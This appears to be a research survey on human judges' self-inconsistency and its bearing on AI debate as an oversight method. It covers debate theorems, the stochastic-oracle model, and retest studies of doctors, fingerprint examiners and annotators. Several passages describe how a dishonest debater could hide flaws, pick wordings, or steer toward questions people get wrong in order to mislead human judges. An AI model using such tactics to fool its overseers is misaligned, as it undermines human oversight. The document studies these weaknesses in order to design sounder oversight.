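Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters were on average 13.2 points more lenient. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. But here they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. A careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy violations from severe ones would count as inconsistent by this measure, even if she never contradicted herself.

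Their advice to developers would fill the gap in both analyses. The simplest version is to repeat 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items in between. In the most thorough version, raters judge 20 to 30 percent of the items again after a week or two, and also rate two wordings of some items in sessions days apart. With both sets of ratings, a developer could compare the effect of rewording with that of plain repetition.

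### Disagreement as information

Developers often have several people label the same item and keep the majority's answer as the "gold label." Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions like whether an image contains a bird. But if someone asks "Hey. Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent," one person might label the reply a yes and another a no without either misunderstanding it.

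Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's verdicts. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that two differing views can't both hold. Her term excludes errors, such as lapses of attention.

Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski supplied some of the best-known evidence for this view in 2019. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People could differ, for example, on whether it follows from children laughing in a yard that they are happy. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski examined the whole distribution of people's judgments of each item instead of reducing it to a single label. According to Plank, they found plausible variation in at least 20 percent of their data.

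Plank argues for keeping the variation because a gold label hides it. An item that splits people 60 to 40 gets the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1, so a system that learns only from the label can't tell which items are contested. Removing contested items wastes data, and Plank cites a study in which removing them made the resulting system worse. She recommends that researchers publish every person's labels and compare systems against the full spread of human answers. It is less clear how best to train on that spread. Plank notes that learning directly from the separate labels has so far shown more promise for images than for language, and that evidence is scarce.

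This view applies to debate judges mainly on questions of taste. If 60 judges prefer Bali and 40 prefer Alaska, the split is information about what people want from a vacation, and a single verdict for Bali would lose that information. If they split the same way over who committed a murder, one group is wrong, though the split may show that the debate was confusing.

Even when a question has no right answer, a label may still be a slip. Plank calls separating errors from signal an important challenge. As with debate verdicts, researchers can't tell from one label per person whether it reflects a lasting view, so they have to ask the same person again.

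Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) make this argument for language data in *Consistency is Key*. Their review of the field found that researchers rarely report whether people agree with themselves, and in their own experiments people were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time. That inconsistency could account for much of what looks like a difference of opinion. If two such people disagreed on 30 percent of items, their lasting differences would add only 5 percentage points to the 25 percent expected from inconsistency alone.

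Repeating a judgment can show that a label is unstable, but not why. The PRISM rater who gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only echoed the question had probably not read it the first time. We can infer this because the reply was plainly useless. On a close question, a reversal might come from carelessness or from real indecision. Haste seems to explain only some reversals. In Jenke and King's data, about half the people who spent two seconds on a question changed their answer, but the rate leveled off at 22 percent among those who took ten seconds or more.

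Having raters judge the same item again also fails to reveal lasting misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of some raters taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may be perfectly consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values when they have only read the instructions differently. The same could happen with debate judges asked to pick the agent that "said the most useful true thing." A judge who puts usefulness first and one who puts truth first could disagree about the same debate every time they read it.

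## The view from debate theory, where a verdict is a probability to be sampled

Computer scientists who study the theory of debate treat each human verdict as a random draw and ask the debaters to give the correct probability. If 75 percent of people would call a study flawed, a debater who says "75 percent" is correct. No single yes or no from a person counts as an error, so the theorists don't need to settle whether a changed verdict is a mistake.

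*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as a stochastic oracle. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions. This one answers each question yes or no with a fixed probability, independently of its other answers.

The model is meant for tasks too long for anyone to check in full. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that ran for at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so the result can vary with the people who carry out the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer as yes if the plan would come out yes more than two-thirds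 of the time, and as no if it would come out yes less than one-third of the time. Their theorem doesn't cover probabilities in between.

### The protocol

Debater A claims that the plan comes out yes, and debater B disputes it. They go through the plan one step at a time.

1. A states the probability that the step comes out yes, given the results of earlier steps. For example, A might say that a person would call a particular study flawed with probability 0.75.
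2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so neither can rig it alone.
3. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the step counts as a yes. Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. Nobody has asked a human anything yet.
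4. B can object that A's probability was wrong. This ends the debate, and the verifier, who enforces the rules, puts that one question to many people. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75, and otherwise B wins.
5. If B never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

People in this protocol answer a question about one step of a debate, and only if B objects, so they never read a whole debate and pick a winner.

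Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debater who follows the rules honestly wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, it will win a majority of 101 debates about 98 percent of the time.

### The cost of precision

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan consists of 100 questions and its result is yes only if every answer is yes. The result is always yes if people always answer yes, but only 37 percent of the time if the chance of a yes on each question drops to 99 percent.

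Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the plan can be. Imagine replacing the people who answer, O, with a different crowd, O′. The plan M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input, its chance of coming out yes changes by at most K times the largest change on any single question:

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| ≤ K × max over z of |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|,

where z ranges over the possible questions. A plan that asks one question and reports the answer has K = 1. In the 100-question plan, a change of 1 point on each question moved the result by 63 points, so K is at least 63.

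The value of K determines how many people the verifier has to ask. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and A loses if the verifier's share differs from A's probability by 1/(4d) or more. The verifier collects 192d² log 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point. With the natural logarithm, the number of answers is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

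Settling one objection about one step takes that many answers because chance fluctuations shrink slowly as a sample grows. If the true probability is 0.75 and the verifier asks 20 people, the share who say yes will often be off by 10 percentage points, and halving the typical error takes four times as many people. For the same reason, a plan with K = 2 needs about 80 million answers.

The figure is no practical proposal, and part of it comes from the method of proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a general bound to guarantee that the verifier's share is within 1/1,200 of the true probability at least 98 percent of the time. The usual bell-curve approximation suggests that 2 million answers would be enough for that. They also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It uses different constants, which they tell readers to trust over the paper's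 if in doubt. (According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version counts only questions to the oracle as computing time.)

The theorem establishes that the number of human answers depends on K and not on the length of the plan. A plan with a billion steps and K = 1 still needs only 20 million answers. But with these constants, debate saves human judgments only if the plan would otherwise require more than 20 million of them.

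The honest debater, A, also needs precision, because to follow the protocol it has to predict the human share to within about 1/1,200 at every step, using what it learned about people in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

### Independent answers

Random variation in single answers does no harm in this model, however large it is. If people are as torn about a step as the vacation judge who picks Bali six times in ten, the debater states a probability of 0.6.

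The answers must be independent, though. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) use the same oracle in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* and specify that this includes answers to the same question asked again. A verifier who saves money by asking one person many times breaks the assumption if that person remembers earlier answers.

Asking one person repeatedly would give the wrong result even if that person had no memory. In the earlier population, half the judges have a verdict probability of 0.9 and half have 0.5. The share will settle at 0.7 if the verifier picks a fresh judge at random for each answer, but near 0.9 or near 0.5 if the verifier asks one judge a thousand times. A debater who correctly said 0.7 would lose in the second case, whichever judge was asked.

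Using fresh judges solves this by including differences between judges in the probability. But as the earlier table of three populations showed, 0.7 can describe judges who all waver or judges who never do. The difference doesn't matter for the protocol, but an experimenter who wants to know whether a judge would have changed her verdict anyway has to distinguish the two cases, and can't do so using the oracle.

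Fresh judges can still share a misconception. If everyone learned the same false fact in school, the judges will make the same mistake even when the verifier samples them independently.

### Two wordings are two questions

The oracle assigns a probability to an exact text. If a debater changes a word, the result is a new question with its own probability, and the model doesn't specify how the two probabilities are related. The Lipschitz condition doesn't limit how much one crowd's answers can change when a question is reworded, because it compares two crowds answering the same question.

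Suppose 60 percent of people would accept "Expedited service takes only two weeks" as an adequate reply to the passport objection, but only 45 percent would accept "For a fee, the passport office will finish in fourteen days." A debater who uses either sentence and states the matching probability, 0.60 or 0.45, is telling the truth, and the opponent has no valid objection. A debater may therefore be able to choose the probability by choosing the wording.

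How much room this leaves depends on who writes the questions. In the caffeine example, the researcher writes the plan in advance, although A still selects the passages from each study that people will see. In a second version of the protocol, A also writes the plan and an argument that it is sound, a text that theorists call a witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume here that if the right answer is no, every possible witness would fail a full human check more than two-thirds of the time. Witnesses that differ only in wording count as separate witnesses, so the theorem assumes that no choice of words can make a false claim pass too often. Experiments would have to test whether that is true of people.

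Holland and colleagues point out that an honest debater can also choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. A debater proving that a bridge is unsafe might pick evidence hinting that the owner neglected maintenance, which would leave the verdict correct but suggest a cause nobody asked about.

Rewording a question can also help reduce errors in human verdicts. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study how to check a single AI system without an opponent. One of their methods works when a small fraction of wrong human answers can't change the result. To meet this condition, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This should help if different wordings mislead people in different directions, but if a debater writes all the versions, they may all favor the same answer.

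### Stability in prover-estimator debate

In a later design, "stability" is a property of arguments, not of judges. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) correct a paper they first posted in 2025, whose main theorem failed because of a faulty definition of stability.

Prover-estimator debate addresses a trick that works in earlier forms of debate, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into subclaims and hides the flaw so well that neither side can find it, even if both know it exists. In the new design, one debater, Alice, breaks up the claim, and the other, Bob, only has to give each subclaim a probability. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They then break up that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question simple enough for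 a person to answer. Alice is rewarded for correctly identifying Bob's errors, so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw from everyone.

But Bob could now defeat a correct argument by slightly biasing many of his estimates. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that small errors in the subclaims have small effects on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

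Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Say there are 600 studies and 400 are positive. For the claim to be false, at least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong. If someone picks 100 at random to be wrong, each positive study has a 100/400 = 1/4 chance of being wrong, and there is certain to be no majority. A probability of 1 is four times 1/4, so ρ = 4.

The definition covers errors that occur together. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority disappears at most 20 percent of the time. It reaches 20 percent if 100 positive studies are wrong together one time in five and none are wrong otherwise. With independent errors, about 20 of the 400 would be wrong, and the majority would almost never disappear.

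Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, contrast this with a claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99, where a single bad paper reverses the conclusion. Here ρ is 50. In their protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With three layers of subclaims, the minimum chance of picking a false one every time is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and 1 in 125,000 for ρ = 50. They prove that no protocol limited to asking people questions can do substantially better.

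Both papers model a judge who gives one fixed answer to each question. The probabilities in prover-estimator debate describe Bob's uncertainty about the answers, while those in Li and colleagues' protocol are Bob's chances of picking each subclaim to pursue. So the claim about the drug can be perfectly stable even if a judge reverses her answer about one particular study after a trivial rewording. Stability only limits how much such reversals can affect the conclusion. If rewording made the answer about each study wrong 5 percent of the time, the conclusion would change at most 20 percent of the time, but at 25 percent a debater might be able to reverse it every time.

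Unstable arguments reduce the usefulness of prover-estimator debate more than its safety. An honest estimator (Bob) can still defeat a false argument, but the prover (Alice) may lose with a true one if it is too unstable.

### Noisy feedback to the debaters

Noise in a debate can also help the debaters learn. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study games with too many possible moves for any player to consider, such as those where a move can be any English sentence. A player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves can do badly. Adding random noise before choosing the reply gives the player much better performance guarantees.

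To see whether this carries over to debate, Chen and colleagues ran debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The language model GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters saw. In one condition, the researchers added a separate random number, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probability shown to each debater. If the judge gave the first answer 0.55, one debater might see 0.70 and the other 0.45. In a second condition, the debaters chose their words with some randomness. A third condition combined both.

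The judge picked the right answer more often in all three conditions than in a control without noise, but only the combined condition was significantly better (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because with three comparisons the probability of getting at least one p-value this low by chance could be as high as 13.5 percent.

The experiment also provides little evidence about noisy verdicts. Chen and colleagues added noise to the feedback and to the debaters' choice of words, but the judge always gave its most likely response, and no people took part.

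### Errors that sampling can't remove

Sampling shows what people tend to say, which may be wrong. If 70 percent of people misread a study, sampling 20 million answers will estimate that percentage very precisely, and a debater who predicted it will win.

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions incorrectly, either an arbitrary set of limited size or a set chosen at random. Such errors are a realistic worry because developers often train a model to imitate human judgments from a limited number of samples, and the imitation has flaws of its own. Human judgments can also be wrong in systematic ways. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*,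 argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on many alignment research tasks. A post about the latter paper adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) takes up the open question. Collecting more answers corrects for noise, but when people are consistently wrong about a question, the only way around the error is to ask different questions. The post proposes a rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may replace the human answers with anything he likes on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

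It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring human error. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally see, but debaters trained to win could steer toward what UK AISI calls an "alien distribution of questions." If every question the debaters asked came from that 1 percent, people would be wrong every time. Since each wording is a separate question in this model, a debater might reach those questions just by rephrasing.

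## How often people reverse their own verdicts

Debate theory can treat each human verdict as a random draw without specifying how much verdicts vary, but an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of rewording needs to know how often people change their verdicts when the wording stays the same. Researchers have shown the same cases twice to doctors, fingerprint examiners and people who label text for AI systems. In most of these studies, people changed between a tenth and a third of their verdicts.

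### Professional judges

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged identical material twice, in experimental tasks that resembled their everyday work. Most of the studies came from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Some repeated part of the material within a single session, and Ashton calls agreement within a session "internal consistency." Others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later, and he calls agreement over this longer gap "temporal stability." Average reliability differed between the two designs and between fields. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of this basic property of human judgment "quite meager."

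Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, used Ashton's test-retest reliability figures to correct their estimates of how accurately people judge. They quote his averages as 0.78 across all fields and 0.73 in medicine, without separating same-session repeats from delayed ones.

A reliability of 0.78 sounds high, but it is a correlation, and we have to convert it to get a flip rate. Many of the judgments that professionals make in such studies are numbers, like the probability that a patient has heart disease. Suppose we turn each number into a verdict by calling it A if it is above the judge's middle score and B if it is below. If the first and second scores jointly follow a bell curve and correlate at r, they fall on opposite sides of the line with probability

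arccos(r) / π,

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. This gives 22 percent for r = 0.78 and 24 percent for r = 0.73. But if 0.78 were the correlation between verdicts that were yes-or-no from the start and split evenly, the flip rate would be half of 1 − 0.78, or 11 percent. So the same reliability can correspond to quite different flip rates, depending on what the researchers correlated.

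Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) counted how often doctors changed their own diagnoses in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, a reanalysis of two datasets. In one, 102 radiologists judged up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The median radiologist changed 21 percent of the diagnoses, and the middle half changed between 14 and 28 percent. In the other, 13 physicians judged 300 images of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and typically changed 13 percent.

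Later medical follow-up had established the right answer for every image. As with the murder mysteries, a radiologist who changes 21 percent of her two-way diagnoses must be wrong at least 10.5 percent of the time. The physicians who judged spines were more consistent than the radiologists and substantially more accurate, which suggests that their images were easier.

### Fingerprints seen again after seven months

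Fingerprint examiners first decide whether a latent print, a print left by accident, is good enough to use. If it is, they compare it with a print taken from a known person and decide that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Seven months later, 72 of them judged 25 of their pairs again. The researchers didn't tell them that they had seen the prints before or how they had done the first time, and the examiners couldn't revise a decision. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs. The non-matching ones were lookalikes from searches of an FBI database covering some 580 million fingers.

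The examiners changed their answer on 14.1 percent of 645 non-matching pairs and 9.7 percent of 792 matching pairs. Both figures exclude pairs that the examiner had got wrong in the first test. How often examiners changed their answer depended heavily on the difficulty of the pair.

| First verdict | Examiner's rating of the comparison | Same examiner changed it | Another examiner did not share it |
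|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Obvious to medium | 8% | 15% |
| Same finger | Difficult or very difficult | 31% | 45% |
| Different fingers | Obvious to medium | 12% | 23% |
| Different fingers | Difficult or very difficult | 30% | 50% |

The examiners rated the difficulty themselves, so they had some idea which of their verdicts would not last.

Very few of the changes were from one verdict to its opposite. All 91 changes on non-matching pairs were between "different fingers" and no conclusion. On matching pairs, only 9 of the 77 changes were from "same finger" to "different fingers." Examiners who are unsure can answer "inconclusive," an option debate judges don't have. If the examiners had tossed a coin every time they reached no conclusion, their flip rate would have been 17 percent on non-matching pairs and 36 percent on matching ones, where a large share of the prints were too poor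 to support any conclusion. Examiners forced to choose would probably reverse themselves less often than that, because they might lean the same way both times.

Ulery and colleagues also retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that matching prints came from different fingers. Examiners repeated only 30 percent of these errors. This 70 percent flip rate is far above 9.7 percent largely because the cases were chosen by their first verdict. A debate judge who picks side A nine times in ten has an ordinary repeat flip rate of 18 percent. If an experimenter retests her only after she picks B, she will reverse herself 90 percent of the time. Rerunning only the surprising verdicts from a debate experiment will inflate the flip rate in the same way.

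### Annotators who label the same text twice

For debate judges without special training, people who label text for AI systems are a better comparison than fingerprint examiners. For their 2025 review, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 reported self-agreement. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. In 15 of the 56, the time between the first and second labels could not be determined. Most of the others had collected both labels in a single session.

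Abercrombie and colleagues paid people to label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Thirty people started and 16 finished everything. They changed 30.8 percent of their labels when deciding whether a text's sentiment was positive, negative or neither, 27.4 percent when deciding whether one sentence followed from another, 25.6 percent when deciding whether a text was offensive, and 19.5 percent on a grammatical task about whether an expression refers to anything.

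These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two of the tasks also offered three labels, which leaves more room for change. But the 14 people who dropped out may have been less careful than the 16 who stayed, which would have lowered the figures. The 16 changed their labels at similar rates, from 18.5 to 32.5 percent, so the researchers could not have fixed the problem by removing a careless minority.

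The same approach gave nearly the same answer for hate speech. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers who were fluent in English to mark 96 texts as hateful or not, and then to do it again between two and eight weeks later. Half of the texts came back in the same language and half in translation. The 22 people who passed every attention check changed 27.7 percent of their labels on the texts that came back unchanged. (On the translated texts they changed 23.1 percent, so the change of language can't be what made them inconsistent.)

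Individuals did differ here, with one person changing only 8.4 percent of labels and another changing 80 percent. Someone who labelled at random would change about half, so the person at 80 percent was consistently giving the opposite answer in the second round. The researchers had shuffled the order of the two response options, and this person may have mixed them up. Without that annotator, who was one of only 22, the average flip rate over all the texts falls from 25.5 percent to 22.9 percent.

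In both experiments, people disagreed with themselves more than 70 percent as often as they disagreed with each other. Ulery and colleagues report about the same proportion for non-matching fingerprints.

Training and supervision may make annotators more consistent. The hate-speech annotators' labels agreed with their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.49. Abercrombie and colleagues contrast this with the kappa of 0.89 that Cercas Curry and others reported in 2021 for experts who labelled abusive language under closer supervision.

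### Preferences between AI answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people's preferences between two AI answers last. Participants read two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to the AI system's memory of facts about them and one without, and said which they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

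They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68 percent). When they had first called one answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent). When they had first called it only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent). The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on the strong ones.

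Ten people is a very small sample. If we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95 percent interval around 68 percent runs from about 57 to 78. For slight preferences it runs from about 41 to 75, which includes the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Even if the strength of a preference made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 58.6 percent for slight preferences and 73.9 percent for stronger ones. The true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed several comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same," and a move from a preference to a tie counted as a change, so outright reversals made up at most 32 percent of the comparisons.

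Two other retests from 2026 look more reassuring, but neither asked people to choose a winner. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again. No second rating was more than one point from the first. This is good evidence that the annotators weren't guessing wildly, since random ratings would fall within one point only about half the time. But a one-point change can be enough to change a judge's verdict. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people assessed the sections of 50 research papers in two rounds, and their rankings of the sections were highly stable.

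### Why no interval gives a pure rate

Memory lowers the flip rate after a short gap, and real changes of mind raise it after a long one.

Suppose a judge has a preferred verdict on every debate and gives it nine times in ten. If she judges the debates again after forgetting them, and her views haven't changed, she will reverse 18 percent of her verdicts. If she rereads them after an hour, and remembers and repeats her verdict on a third of them, the rate drops to 12 percent. If she rereads them after a year, she may remember nothing but have come to prefer the opposite verdict, equally strongly, on a tenth of them. She will then reverse herself on 82 percent of that tenth, which raises her overall rate to 24 percent. An experimenter who used the one-hour figure would underestimate her ordinary inconsistency because of her memory, and one who used the one-year figure would overestimate it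 because her views had changed.

The evidence suggests that people become less consistent as the gap between their verdicts grows, at least for short gaps. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that varied the gap. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tried gaps from a few minutes to a few days and found that people's ratings became less consistent as the gap grew. Li and others (2010) had people match words in a sentence to words in its translation, and found that consistency fell steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. In the hate-speech experiment, by contrast, people who came back after eight weeks seemed no less consistent than those who came back after two, though there were few data points.

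Ulery and colleagues have the best comparison of short and long gaps between repeat verdicts. During their first test, examiners sometimes came across the same latent print twice, typically a week apart. In 7.8 percent of these cases, they changed their minds about whether the print was good enough to identify someone. After seven months the figure was 10.3 percent, so most of the inconsistency appeared within days. We can't tell whether the extra 2.5 points came from fading memory or from real changes in the examiners' standards.

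Practice can change standards too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the same texts after a long period of annotation. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442 on alpha, a chance-corrected index like kappa. According to the paper, perfect self-agreement would have left no room for them to get better at the task. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, but among non-experts it went from 0.290 to 0.286, so the non-experts did not learn a shared standard. They still agreed less with their own earlier labels than the experts did (0.394 against 0.514), and learning a shared standard can't explain their lower self-consistency.

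*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) provides a clearer case of change between rounds. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Each annotator's second scores correlated only moderately with their own first scores. The two annotators' second scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.678. This would be very unlikely if both had kept fixed views and made equally large random errors in each round. They must have started to score more carefully or come to understand the scale in the same way, so their changes should not all be counted as noise.

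If judges all drift in one direction, experimenters can detect it because the totals change. In the fingerprint retest, the share of latent prints that examiners considered good enough to identify someone rose from 61 to 63 percent, a small shift compared with the 10.3 percent of decisions that changed. Drift in opposite directions cancels out in the totals, so experimenters need a third reading to detect it. If judges' views are drifting, their third verdicts should match their second better than their first. Converse looked for this pattern in his voters and did not find it.

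### Hiding the repeats

To limit memory without waiting for months, experimenters usually disguise the repeats. They mix them with new filler cases, put many other cases between the two readings, and do not mention that any case will appear twice. Kaufmann and colleagues list a study by Levi in which nine physicians estimated the chance of heart disease for 280 patient cases, with 60 replications. With that many similar cases, it is hard to remember one's earlier estimates.

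Fillers also keep judges from realizing that the session is a test of their consistency. Ulery and colleagues used no fillers in their retest, so all 25 pairs were repeats. They relied instead on the seven-month gap and the difficulty of remembering one smudged print among a hundred.

Repeated debates are harder to disguise. A judge who has read a debate about a passport that won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali will probably recognize the story a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between repeats, which takes little time when each item is a short chatbot answer. If each debate takes 15 minutes to read and judge, 20 of them take five hours.

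An item altered so that the judge won't recognize it is no longer a repeat. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* saw each repeated pair with the two responses in reverse order. This makes recognition less likely and their stability more impressive, but if their ratings had changed, the new order could have been the reason. Replacing Bali with Fiji in the vacation debate would be worse, since the judge may have views about Fiji.

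A simpler safeguard is to ask judges, after the second verdict, whether they recognized the debate. If those who did reversed themselves much less often, memory is probably lowering the reversal rate. This is only a rough check, because the debates people remember may also be the ones they felt sure about.

### The rates side by side

Where the researchers' figures allow it, the table gives the share of verdicts that changed. It includes Jenke and King's surveys as an example of repeats within one session.

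| Task | Source | Gap | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judgments in several fields | Ashton | Same session to several months | Average reliability | 0.78 |
| Is this latent print good enough to identify someone? | Ulery and colleagues | About a week | Decisions changed | 7.8% |
| The same question | Ulery and colleagues | Seven months | Decisions changed | 10.3% |
| Do these prints match? (matching pairs) | Ulery and colleagues | Seven months | Answers changed, out of three options | 9.7% |
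| Do these prints match? (non-matching pairs) | Ulery and colleagues | Seven months | Answers changed, out of three options | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis from spine images | Litvinova and colleagues | Three months | Diagnoses changed | 13% |
| Diagnosis from mammograms | Litvinova and colleagues | Three to nine months | Diagnoses changed, median | 21% |
| Mostly choices between two candidates | Jenke and King | Same survey | Answers changed | 23% |
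| Four text-labelling tasks | Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025 | Two weeks | Labels changed | 25.8% |
| Is this text hateful? (same language) | Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023 | Two to eight weeks | Labels changed | 27.7% |
| Which AI answer is better? | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Three days | Preferences not repeated | 32% |

Choosing between two AI answers is the task most similar in form to judging a debate, because the judge reads two competing texts and picks one. But those participants were saying which answer they liked, and 75 comparisons are too few to estimate the reversal rate precisely. For debates with a right answer, reading mammograms is closer in substance, because the radiologist has to commit to one of two verdicts on uncertain evidence, though she has years of training and looks at pictures instead of arguments. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another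 is also similar, since it is a judgment about what a text supports. Annotators changed 27.4 percent of their labels on that task.

Someone planning a debate experiment without her own data could reasonably start by assuming a repeat flip rate of 20 to 30 percent. The actual rate could be very different, because none of these tasks had two opponents writing to persuade the judge. Two equally skilled debaters might leave the judge undecided, which would move the rate toward 50 percent, while a decisive argument from one side might bring it close to zero.

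## Whether the variation is random, and what averaging removes

If judges reverse a quarter of their verdicts on identical debates, recruiting more judges solves the problem if the variation is independent and has no direction. Independence means that one judge's lapse doesn't help predict another judge's lapse or her own next verdict, as debate theory assumes of its stochastic oracle. The variation has no direction if it pushes verdicts toward side A as often and as far as toward side B.

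### Some cases produce more reversals than others

Litvinova and colleagues explain doctors' reversals with the self-consistency model, which the psychologist Asher Koriat published in 2012. As in Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, a judge draws a fresh sample at each reading. Here it is a small odd number of cues from the case or from memory, and she goes with the majority of them. Each cue points to the right answer with probability p. If P is the resulting chance of a correct verdict, the chance of a reversal, I, is 2P(1 − P), as for the torn vacation judge. With five cues per reading, the model gives these figures:

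| Chance that a cue points the right way (p) | Chance of a correct verdict (P) | Chance of a reversal (I) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

In the last row, the evidence is so misleading that nearly every judge repeatedly gets the case wrong. Litvinova and colleagues call cases "wicked" when the cues tend to point to the wrong answer and "kind" when they tend to point to the right one.

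In the model, a judge's confidence depends on how lopsided her cues are. She is much more confident when she draws five cues on one side than when she draws three against two. She doesn't know what other judges decided, but the mixed evidence that makes them disagree also gives her narrow majorities of cues. So the model predicts that when experts disagree about a case, each of them will be less confident and more likely to reverse their own verdict.

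Both predictions held for the mammograms and the spine images. When doctors' first diagnoses of an image differed more, individual doctors were less sure of their diagnosis and changed it more often months later. This was true of mammograms whether or not the majority was right, but the evidence for spine images was less conclusive when the majority was wrong. How often doctors changed their diagnosis also varied much more between images than between doctors.

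A rough calculation also shows that the reversals can't have been spread evenly. The typical radiologist was right about 72 percent of the time in the first round. If every radiologist had a 72 percent chance of being right on every mammogram, they would have changed about 40 percent of their diagnoses. They changed 21 percent, so on many mammograms they must have been strongly inclined toward one diagnosis.

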